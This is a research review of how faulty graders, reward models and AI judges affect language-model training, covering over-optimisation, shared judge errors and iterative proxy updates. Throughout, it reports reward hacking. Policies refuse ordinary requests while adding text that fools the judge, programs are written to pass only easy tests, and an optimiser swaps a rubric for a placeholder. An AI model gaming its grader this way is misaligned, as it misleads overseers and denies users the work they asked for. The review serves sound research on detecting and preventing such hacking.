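Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. If errors depend only on whether an output is right or wrong, their effect on learning follows from

J = 1 − (share of wrong outputs accepted) − (share of right outputs rejected)

A grader that accepts 80% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7, which means right outputs earn 0.7 more reward than wrong ones on average, instead of 1. The policy then learns more slowly but in the right direction, though its final accuracy can be lower if training time is limited. This calculation no longer describes training when the grader's errors depend on a feature that the policy can recognise. Most of the evidence in the review comes from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained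 a policy used a Qwen model.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors. They trained small models on long sums, where a program can check every answer, and added errors to the program's verdicts. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the program accepted every output containing the word "python", the model began to write code with made-up results, and by the end almost none of its answers were right. Accepting every output containing "Certainly" did less harm, because the model added the word to mostly correct reasoning.

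A grader's initial error rate did not predict the quality of the trained policies. One grader accepted wrong sums close to the true value whether they were too high or too low, and another accepted them in only one direction. The second grader made fewer errors at first but produced worse policies, probably because it trained them to guess consistently too high or consistently too low.

Systematic rejections of right answers usually only delayed learning. When the grader rejected everything in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, which didn't make its answers wrong, and then improved at the sums. The results on capitals were different because the policy couldn't change whether a question was about the Roman Empire, so abstaining was its best way to avoid a reward of zero.

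### Errors shared between judges

Adding judges does little to correct a mistake that they all share. When one of Yue and Vance's four judges rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. A majority vote of five judges was better than any single judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Yet at the 35% setting, the vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers about former states, and the policies trained with it refused to name 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the capitals they had known. A more lenient vote would have rejected only two to four of the 12, but the researchers did not train with it.

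Training without a judge worked better. The answer key was whatever answer at least 20 of the untrained model's 32 samples agreed on, and where there was no such answer, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Policies trained this way scored only 0.2 points below those trained with the real answer key, and refused 9–11% of the former capitals. But Qwen was overconfident on one dataset and needed a stricter cut-off, and finding that cut-off requires some labelled answers. The runs also lasted only 120 steps, and Gupta and Joshi describe longer runs in which rewards based on a model's own votes eventually made its accuracy collapse.

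*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found that models share mistakes. It compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

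Hossain and colleagues found the same among judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, so the three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Combining leading models with weaker open-weight ones made the errors more varied, but a vote of a mixed panel of 11 was slightly less accurate than a vote of the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

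Shared errors can also concentrate on one kind of item. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. In about half of these mistakes, the judges wrongly chose "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of the items. A unanimous panel can therefore be wrong in a consistent direction, and a policy could learn that error.

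A judge may also share errors with the policy it grades. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models judging answers to questions about medical images accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even without knowing who had written them. Meta's judge for research plans was a copy of the policy's starting model, which makes such errors more likely.

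Yue and Vance's results suggest how much of the effect of rewarding wrong answers carries over to new questions. The figure was about 9% for wrong answers that only one judge accepted, and 26% when the researchers also counted those that the judges accepted in common. Half to two-thirds of the shared part came from the form of the answer and the kind of question. A false fact that a judge and its policy share may therefore affect only the question where the judge rewarded it, while a shared preference for a kind of answer is more likely to spread.

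## When the judge's score rises and quality does not

The planted errors in the previous section show that a policy can learn to satisfy a faulty grader instead of doing the task. Nobody knows an ordinary judge's errors in advance, so researchers look for over-optimisation, in which the judge's score keeps rising while the expert's score falls. To detect this, they need a more trustworthy score at many points during training. Experts can't supply that many scores, so most researchers use a stronger model instead.

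### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, as the truth. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used its choices to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy against each proxy and had the gold model score the policy's answers during training. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

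The researchers related the gold score to how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average over the trained policy's answers:

KL = average of ln(probability of the answer now / probability at the start)

If every answer that the policy writes has become twice as likely as it was at the start, KL is ln 2, or 0.69. The distance d is the square root of KL, and for reinforcement learning the gold score follows

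R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain over the starting policy, α sets how steeply the gold score climbs, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. The formula fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinite slope.

The gold score peaks where its slope, α − β − β ln d, is zero, which is at a distance of d = e^(α/β − 1). The peak score is β times this distance. The table uses invented coefficients, with α = 0.6 and two values of β.

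| Distance d | KL | Gold score, β = 0.20 | Gold score, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 4.1 | 16 | 1.30 | 1.01 (peak) |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 (peak) | 0.74 |
| 12.0 | 144 | 1.24 | −0.25 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0.00 | −3.01 |

With the lower β, the policy can move almost twice as far before its quality starts to fall, and its quality rises about 50% more. In the experiments, larger proxies had a lower β, while α hardly changed. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and above that number more data helped.

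In these experiments, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy worked like stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score at any given distance from that policy, though Gao and colleagues caution that other training settings might change this result.

Random errors alone would not make the gold score fall. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of the same width, then answers with a proxy score one point higher are half a point better on average, however high the scores go. The policy keeps improving, though by less than its reward rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in those data, the proxy will keep rewarding extra length after the extra length stops improving the answers.

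*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits training without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in that score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the number of comparisons limits the gain. In their simplified model, the average gain in the gold score cannot exceed

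σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of gold scores, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further cannot raise the ceiling and risks over-optimisation. If p is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about a fifth. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a formula of this shape explained 97–99% of the variation in the gold score.

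The returns from adding more labels of the same kind therefore shrink quickly. But all these experiments used a model as the gold standard, and Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their proxies may resemble the gold model more than they would resemble people. They also expected their law to break down if policies could actively manipulate the proxy.

### Judges that reason before scoring

One proposed remedy is a judge that reasons in writing before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), at Meta and Yale, tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. GPT-OSS-120B served as the gold judge and scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores. Some learned to give a score immediately, while others learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning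 and were then trained further to match its scores. The researchers then used the smaller judges' scores as rewards to train policies built on three small models for up to 1,200 steps.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. With the reasoning judges, the gold score rose as well, slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster.

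The judges' agreement with the gold judge did not predict this difference. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha on held-out answers. This measure is similar to kappa but also works for numerical scales.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score stayed high in training? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | No |
| 14B, no reasoning, with gold judge's rubrics | 0.90 | No |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | No |
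| 4B, reasoning, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 0.89 | Yes |

The judge with the highest agreement still led to over-optimisation, and two judges with an agreement of 0.86 led to opposite results. Policies exploited their judge more when it wrote about 43 tokens of reasoning than when it wrote about 200, and both sets of policies were weaker than those trained with a judge that wrote nearly 1,000.

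The apparent success was false. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that misled the judge into treating the refusals as correct. The Llama policy did this consistently across the about 100 answers they inspected. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target the trick, but it kept working.

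The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative-writing half of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy's answers to those of the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 89.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5, a far stronger model than Llama, scored 85.2%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so they may share the weakness. The policies built on the two Qwen models did much worse on this benchmark.

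No experts rated these answers, but a non-expert can tell that refusing to write an essay fails the task. If Liu and colleagues had relied on the gold score alone, they would have reported that reasoning judges solve the problem. A gold model can detect over-optimisation only as long as it doesn't also give high scores to the bad answers that the judge rewards.

### Biases planted in a rubric judge

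With real judges, several biases act at once and nobody can observe an answer's true quality directly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term while true quality stagnates or falls. To make the two visible separately, the researchers built a judge with a known bias:

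reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

An ordinary rubric judge gives the clean score. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer contains the favoured feature and to 0 otherwise. An answer with the feature and a clean score of 0.4 gets a total score of 0.9, so it beats an answer with a clean score of 0.8 and no feature.

The researchers tested four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, explicit self-praise and a fixed layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias. The two exceptions were blessings in the instruction task and the fixed layout in the health task, perhaps because the policy rarely produced these features by chance.

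The table shows when exploitation began. The researchers defined this as the point when there was a gap between the reward and the clean score, and a high share of top-scoring answers had the feature. The odds ratio compares the odds of finding the feature in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means the feature was equally common in both.

| Favoured feature | Task | Odds ratio | Exploited from step |
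|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Fixed layout | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Blessings | Health | 1.02 | 68 |

Policies were slower to exploit features that were less common in good answers. A likely reason is that training reinforces whatever appears in good answers, so features that are common in them spread. There were only six runs, and the pattern did not hold perfectly. Late exploitation still matters in practice, because a developer who tested the self-praising judge for 300 steps would have found nothing wrong.

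The clean score came from another model, Qwen3.5-27B, rather than from experts, but benchmark results support the claim that quality suffered. On IFBench, a test of verifiable instructions, training with the clean score alone raised the policy's score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 23.7. On HealthBench, the score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without the bias and fell to 36.1 with it. On Arena-Hard, where a model compares whole answers, the self-praising policy from the instruction task scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed the decline.

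Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in training logs. It is given the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores from each step, but not the planted bias. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a shortcut that might explain the rising score, counts how often the shortcut appears, and narrows down when the shortcut began to spread. The best version detected all six cases. Four of its estimated starting points fell within the reference range, and the other two were off by five or six steps.

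General coding agents also detected the hacking in all six runs, but some placed its start hundreds of steps too early or about a hundred too late. Two simpler monitors, which examined steps in isolation, missed all three health runs. Self-praise in a single answer may look harmless, and the problem becomes clear only when it spreads. The comparison covered only runs with hacking and a single bias, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or how well it would handle a real judge's mixed biases.

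A judge without planted biases can cause similar problems. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes medical and science policies that gained reward from weak judges without scoring better with a panel of stronger models. The researchers had calibrated the panel against medical and science experts on individual criteria, which is the closest any of these training experiments came to an expert check. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, 39% of the criteria that a weak medical judge newly credited early in training were credited wrongly, rising to 65% later on.

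A stronger judge showed no such increase. Yet when other models compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Training on a rubric that mostly lists things to include can therefore make a policy's answers worse, even when the judge applies the rubric correctly.

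### Six attempts to calibrate a judge

An obvious response to bias in a judge is to improve its instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports the results of trying this in commercial systems for reviewing contracts and code. In these systems, a model called the optimiser rewrites another model's prompt, tests the new version and keeps it if the score improves. This search changes a prompt, not a model's parameters, but it can exploit a judge's errors as training can.

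In one system, an agent flagged problems in contracts and explained them, and a judge checked whether its explanations matched those of human reviewers. The judge was more likely to pass explanations that contained certain terms. The optimiser detected this pattern and instructed the agent to use those terms in every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in identifying problems did not improve.

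Another system tuned the judge itself so that its ratings of code repositories on a five-point scale would match reference ratings. In an early version, the optimiser replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained usable ratings, so the software filled in a 3 each time. The constant 3 had an average error of 0.92 against the reference ratings, compared with 0.96 for the judge's earlier scores, so the system accepted the placeholder.

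Wahi later revised the judge's prompt six times and tested each revision on 54 repositories. The counts of exact matches below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Round | Change | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in back-end code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
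| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for leaks in interface code | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score, not after it | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of improving the judge's instructions produced no measurable gain. Moving the score later in the output helped, presumably because a judge that gives its score first can only justify it afterwards. Wahi concludes that constraining what a judge can do works better than instructing it. The evidence is thin, since the improvement over the original rubric amounts to three repositories in a single run.

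Clearer instructions might fail, because telling a judge to look more carefully doesn't help if it has already seen the fault and mistaken it for a strength. One code library, for example, silently discarded every error, which makes bugs hard to find. The judge noticed this, praised it as defensive programming and rated the library 4 out of 5.

Senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 repositories, although the paper sometimes calls the set expert-labelled. A model labelled the other 39, after being tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' ratings on average. Wahi admits that this puts a model in the position the paper warns against.

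The judge reached 80% exact agreement on the 15 repositories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on all 54. If those 15 were the ones the engineers had rated, the judge matched the labels on about 12 of them and on only 16 of the other 39. Wahi attributes the gap to tuning on too small a set, but the change from human to model labels could also explain part of it.

Wahi lets fixed rules overrule the judge. For example, the system rejects a new prompt if it changes the required output format, even if the judge approves. Some test cases also have a reference answer that no honest analysis could produce, so a perfect score triggers an investigation. In one contract test, agents that could read stored answers passed all 47 cases, including an impossible one, but only 68.1% once the researchers removed that access.

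### Hurried people can be misled too

None of these studies had experts rate a trained policy's answers, and human raters might not have caught every problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people with little time could spot a model's errors. Thirty-five readers, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide whether a model had answered a question about a long passage correctly. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

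The researchers knew which outputs were correct because several people without a time limit had settled the answers to the reading questions, and each program had about 34 tests. The policies were small models trained against proxies for human approval. After training, the raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs, but the share that was correct hardly rose. The table shows how often raters approved wrong outputs on problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

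| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming proxy shows how good agreement with human raters can hide the problem. In a pilot, people mostly tried two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two raters, while actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with those verdicts. The proxy agreed with the raters because it also relied on a few simple tests, and the policy learned to write faulty programs that passed them.

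In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute much of this evidence. They found that the reading policy had trained on passages cut so short that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage. A policy trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it may learn to give answers that only sound correct.

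Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer policy model and giving both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the newer policy model or other changes also made a difference.

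The rerun covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the human ratings. In the programming task, the truncation affected only about a third of the problems, so the criticism applies less to that result. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but think the original study greatly overstates how strongly ordinary training leads models to do so.

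Other work also casts doubt on human ratings as a standard. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, the share of a model's answers receiving the top satisfaction rating rose sharply to more than 80%, but empty rhetoric, unverified claims and misleading half-truths also became more common. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in one dataset, people's ratings of identical content ranged from one end of the scale to the other.

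For a developer choosing a source of reward, the fair comparison is therefore between a proxy and the human labels the budget would buy. Those labels may come from someone who has three minutes to assess a passage of about 5,000 tokens. An AI judge can read the whole passage every time, and one trained on careful experts' scores might make fewer mistakes than a hurried person. But even a hurried person would have noticed that the Llama policy had refused to write the essay.

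## Updating the proxy with fresh expert feedback during training

As training changes the outputs a proxy has to score, a developer can ask the expert to grade some of the new ones and use those grades to update the proxy. Ye and Benton tested this on short stories and research plans, using a stronger Claude model in place of the human expert.

Ye and Benton chose this design as a scaled-down version of the real problem. A small model can grade stories, but with poorer judgement than Claude Opus, much as a strong AI judge may have poorer judgement than a human expert. Unlike a person, Opus can score every output in a training run. They could therefore train one policy directly on Opus's scores and see how much of that policy's improvement they could get with far fewer Opus scores. OpenAI's gold reward model served a similar purpose.

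The procedure has four steps.

1. The expert critiques and scores a batch of the starting policy's outputs, and the researchers use these to improve the proxy.
2. The policy trains against the proxy, either for a fixed number of steps or until over-optimisation begins.
3. The expert critiques and scores a fresh batch from the current policy.
4. The researchers update the proxy, and training continues from where it stopped.

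Noticing that over-optimisation has begun also takes expert scores, which a developer with human experts would have to pay for.

### The two tasks and the performance gap

In the first task, Qwen3-8B wrote stories of about 1,000 words on a suggested topic, and Claude Opus 4.1 graded them as the expert. Its instructions were to value coherence and technique, mark down clichés and explicit philosophical musing, and have no preference about themes. Opus wrote a critique, considered the score, and then gave a number from 0 to 100.

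In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment. One person had to be able to finish the experiment in about a week, on a budget of $30,000 a month. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the plans on a scale where 50 meant the work of a median alignment researcher and 100 that of a world-class one. It graded them without results from the experiments they proposed.

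The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

(P − S) / (E − S)

S is the starting policy's average expert score, E is the average after training directly on the expert's scores, and P is the average after training on the proxy. If S is 40, E is 70 and P is 52, training on the proxy has recovered 12 of the 30 points between S and E, or 40% of the gap.

The expert model, Opus, both supplies the reward for E and scores the result. Full recovery means that a policy gets as high a score from Opus as one trained on Opus's rewards. If Opus overrates some kind of story, both policies' scores could be inflated.

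An unimproved proxy, the small model with the expert's grading prompt, recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for plans.

### Better instructions for the proxy

The least resource-intensive way to improve the proxy is to change its prompt without updating its parameters. A strong model writes a rubric by reading stories that both the proxy and the expert have graded, comparing their reasons, and looking for systematic blind spots in the proxy's judgement. It is instructed to focus on why one story deserves a higher score than another. Ye and Benton also tried showing the proxy examples that the expert had graded for the same writing prompt.

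These methods recovered up to about 35% of the gap in both tasks, with 50 times fewer expert samples for stories and 30 times fewer for plans. That is a large improvement for stories, where the unimproved proxy recovered 8%, but no improvement for plans, where it had already recovered 39%. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may gain less from explicit guidance on how to score.

### Fine-tuning on the expert's critiques

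Fine-tuning the proxy to reproduce the expert's whole assessment, from critique to score, worked much better. The table shows the five settings that Ye and Benton tested.

| Task and setting | First batch | Each later batch | Training steps between batches | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
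| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

The policy wrote 64 stories per step, so in the ultra-light setting it wrote 32,000 between updates, and the expert graded 1,500. For stories, fine-tuning recovered about 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer samples than training directly on the expert's scores, and all of it with three times fewer. For plans, it recovered the whole gap with ten times fewer. The lighter story settings fell short mainly because training became unstable in later rounds, which different training settings might have prevented.

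The expert's workload is much smaller, but still large for one person. A twentieth of 100,000 stories is 5,000, and reading them at ten minutes each would take more than 800 hours, not including the time to write critiques.

Small batches would not have worked for stories, because fine-tuning the proxy on too few critiques made it agree with the expert less than it had before training. Agreement rose above its starting level only after somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 samples. The judge of philosophical arguments, a larger model that gave a rating without a critique, improved with only a few hundred.

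Human experts may prefer commenting on a story to scoring it precisely out of 100, so Ye and Benton also tried leaving out the expert's scores. The proxy read a story along with the expert's critique, then wrote its own assessment and chose a score. The researchers discarded assessments that mentioned the expert's critique and trained the proxy to write the others from the story alone. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as did both direct imitation with the same number of samples and a version that included the expert's scores.

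### Scores without critiques

In the opposite experiment, Ye and Benton discarded the expert's critiques and trained a proxy to predict the expert's scores directly, using as many graded stories as in the heavy setting. Over-optimisation began within 200 steps in every round. Each update sharply increased the proxy's agreement with the expert on the policy's current stories, but the agreement disappeared again within a few hundred steps.

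One explanation is that it is hard to tell from a score alone which feature of a story earned it. Ye, Greenlee and colleagues likewise report in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* that reward models trained on scores quickly overfit to superficial features.

The proxy trained on critiques also wrote a critique before scoring each new story, while the other proxy gave its score immediately. The critique-trained proxy's greater robustness could therefore come from what it learned from the critiques or from the extra reasoning during scoring. The experiments at Meta and Yale suggest that reasoning alone isn't enough, since a judge that reasoned but had never seen the gold judge's reasoning was still over-optimised.

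### Why correlation predicts progress

Ye and Benton wanted to know whether they could predict a proxy's usefulness without a full training run. Suppose that the policy writes output y for prompt x with probability π(y|x), and that the expert gives it the score R(x, y). The policy's average expert score is

J = average over prompts of Σ π(y|x) R(x, y)

A training step changes the probabilities but not the expert's opinion of any output, so J changes by the average of Σ Δπ(y|x) R(x, y). To a first approximation, the step raises or lowers each probability in proportion to the output's advantage under the proxy, which is its proxy score minus the average for that prompt:

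Δπ(y|x) ≈ η π(y|x) A_proxy(x, y)

where η is the size of the step. Substituting this gives

ΔJ ≈ η × average of (R × A_proxy)

The proxy's advantages average zero within each prompt, so subtracting the expert's average score for the prompt from R changes nothing. That turns R into the expert's own advantage, and the average product of two advantages is their covariance. For a single prompt, the predicted gain is therefore

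η × ρ × σ_expert × σ_proxy

where ρ is the correlation between the two raters' scores and each σ is the spread of one rater's scores. Spreads can't be negative, so the sign of the correlation determines whether the expert's average rises or falls.

For example, suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of four stories.

| Story | Expert score | Expert advantage | Proxy score | Proxy advantage | New probability |
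|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | −15 | 62 | −3 | 24.25% |
| B | 50 | −5 | 60 | −5 | 23.75% |
| C | 60 | +5 | 70 | +5 | 26.25% |
| D | 70 | +15 | 68 | +3 | 25.75% |

The average product of the advantages is (45 + 25 + 25 + 45) / 4 = 35, and the correlation is 0.76. With η = 0.01, the predicted gain is 0.35 points. The new probabilities raise the average expert score from 55 to 55.35, even though the proxy ranks A above B and C above D.

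The formula also shows why training is slow when a proxy gives nearly equal scores to everything. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found in practice that both the proxy reward and the true reward rose faster when the reward model's scores varied more across the starting policy's outputs. Some training algorithms compensate for low variation by dividing advantages by their spread.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves a related result for training that imitates only outputs counted as successes. When a proxy defines success, the ratio of the resulting gain to the gain under the true criterion equals the correlation between the proxy and true advantages, multiplied by a factor for how strongly the policy's choices affect success under each criterion.

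### Where the prediction fails

Ye and Benton found that positive correlation sometimes led to higher expert scores, but in later rounds the expert's score could fall while the correlation was still positive. Their approximations mostly predicted gains even when the score fell. Around step 560 of a story run, a more detailed estimate did predict a fall, but a much smaller one than occurred.

They suggest that quality can fall more suddenly than it rises. A policy that becomes incoherent, invents facts or writes far too much can get much worse within a few steps. A formula that assumes small, smooth changes would miss these drops.

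An average correlation can also mislead because the spread of scores differs between prompts. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 on one prompt, where the expert's scores have a spread of 2 points, and −0.3 on another, where the spread is 15. The average correlation is 0.25. But if the proxy's scores are equally spread on both prompts, the contributions are proportional to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and −0.3 × 15 = −4.5, so the formula predicts that the expert's average score will fall.

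The correlation also declined during training, and tended to decline faster for proxies that were easier to over-optimise. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that a correlation measured on one policy's outputs does not constrain outputs that policy never produces. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), the proxy's influence grows exponentially as the developer weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

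Correlation with the expert still helped Ye and Benton choose between proxies made in similar ways, because the proxies with higher correlation generally trained better policies.

### Newer outputs and more of them

To test the updates separately, Ye and Benton trained a new policy from scratch with each of the story proxies from successive rounds. The proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on outputs close to the starting policy's, but after several hundred steps the later ones agreed better. Policies trained with the second- and third-round proxies recovered the whole gap, while the policy trained with the first-round proxy, which had been exposed only to the starting policy's stories, did not.

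The later proxies had also trained on more stories, so this test doesn't separate the benefit of newer examples from the benefit of more examples. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They repeated the usual RLHF process four times with very small models, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. In one version, each round's proxy trained only on about 1,000 comparisons of the latest policy's answers, so the amount of data stayed the same from round to round. The fourth round still did much better than the first. Policies trained against the first proxy fell below a gold score of zero once they had moved far enough from the starting policy, while those in the fourth round stayed above zero.

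Keeping all the old comparisons alongside the new ones worked best. But improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four with every method.

Wolf and colleagues also found that an over-optimised policy was hard to repair with a better proxy. Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most reliable choice. Ye and Benton normally kept training the same policy, which may have contributed to the instability in their lighter settings.

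More frequent updates can save more labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 comparisons. Their algorithm also used estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. They project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, far beyond the range they tested. Here too, the human choices were simulated and the results scored by a separate reward model, though one trained on real human feedback.

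Updating was less useful for research plans than for stories. Over-optimisation was more sudden in the Haiku experiments, and further rubric updates, graded examples or rounds of fine-tuning often barely improved the proxy's agreement with the expert. Much of the success on research plans may therefore have come from the first few thousand critiques rather than the updates.

### Judges trained on human critiques

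As of October 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the whole procedure with human experts. But two studies have tested whether critiques written by people make better training material than verdicts alone. Both used HelpSteer3, a public collection of paired answers in which human annotators explained their preferences.

Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba found in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) that Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed in 26% of the cases where its verdict was correct. They then trained two judges, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. A correct verdict earned a reward of 1, with a bonus if the main points of the judge's critique matched those of a human critique. After about 70 training steps, both judges were consistently more accurate than copies rewarded only for correct verdicts. All the judges wrote critiques before deciding,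 so the advantage came from the content of the human critiques.

The human critiques also provided information that an AI grader lacked. On 49 hand-checked examples, GPT-5 mini correctly classified whether a judge's critique was sound 49% of the time on its own and 86% when it compared the critique's main points with those in the human critique.

In a later study, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained judges on 60,000 pairs of answers, of which 12,000 had human critiques. They used a model to turn each human critique into a list of key points and trained a second model to write such lists for pairs without one. A judge's critique then received the score

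2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of key points it covered correctly, u the number it missed and e the number it got wrong. Three correct, one missed and one wrong gives 6/9, or 0.67. Judges earned this bonus only if their verdict was right. The table shows average scores over seven tests of reward models.

| Training | Data | Qwen3-4B judge | Gemma3-12B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.9 | 63.1 |
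| Imitate human critiques | 12,000 critiqued pairs | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reward correct verdicts | All 60,000 pairs | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Reward verdicts and reasons like the human's | 12,000 critiqued pairs | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Reward verdicts and key points | All 60,000 pairs | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Training on 12,000 pairs with critiques worked nearly as well as training on 60,000 verdicts, which supports the claim that a judge learns more from each human judgement when it comes with a critique. But imitating the critiques, the method that worked best for Ye and Benton, made the smaller judge worse and helped the larger one less than training on verdicts did. Opus followed a fixed procedure in its critiques, leading up to a score. Critiques from many annotators probably vary more in what they cover and how they reach a preference, which could make them harder to imitate.

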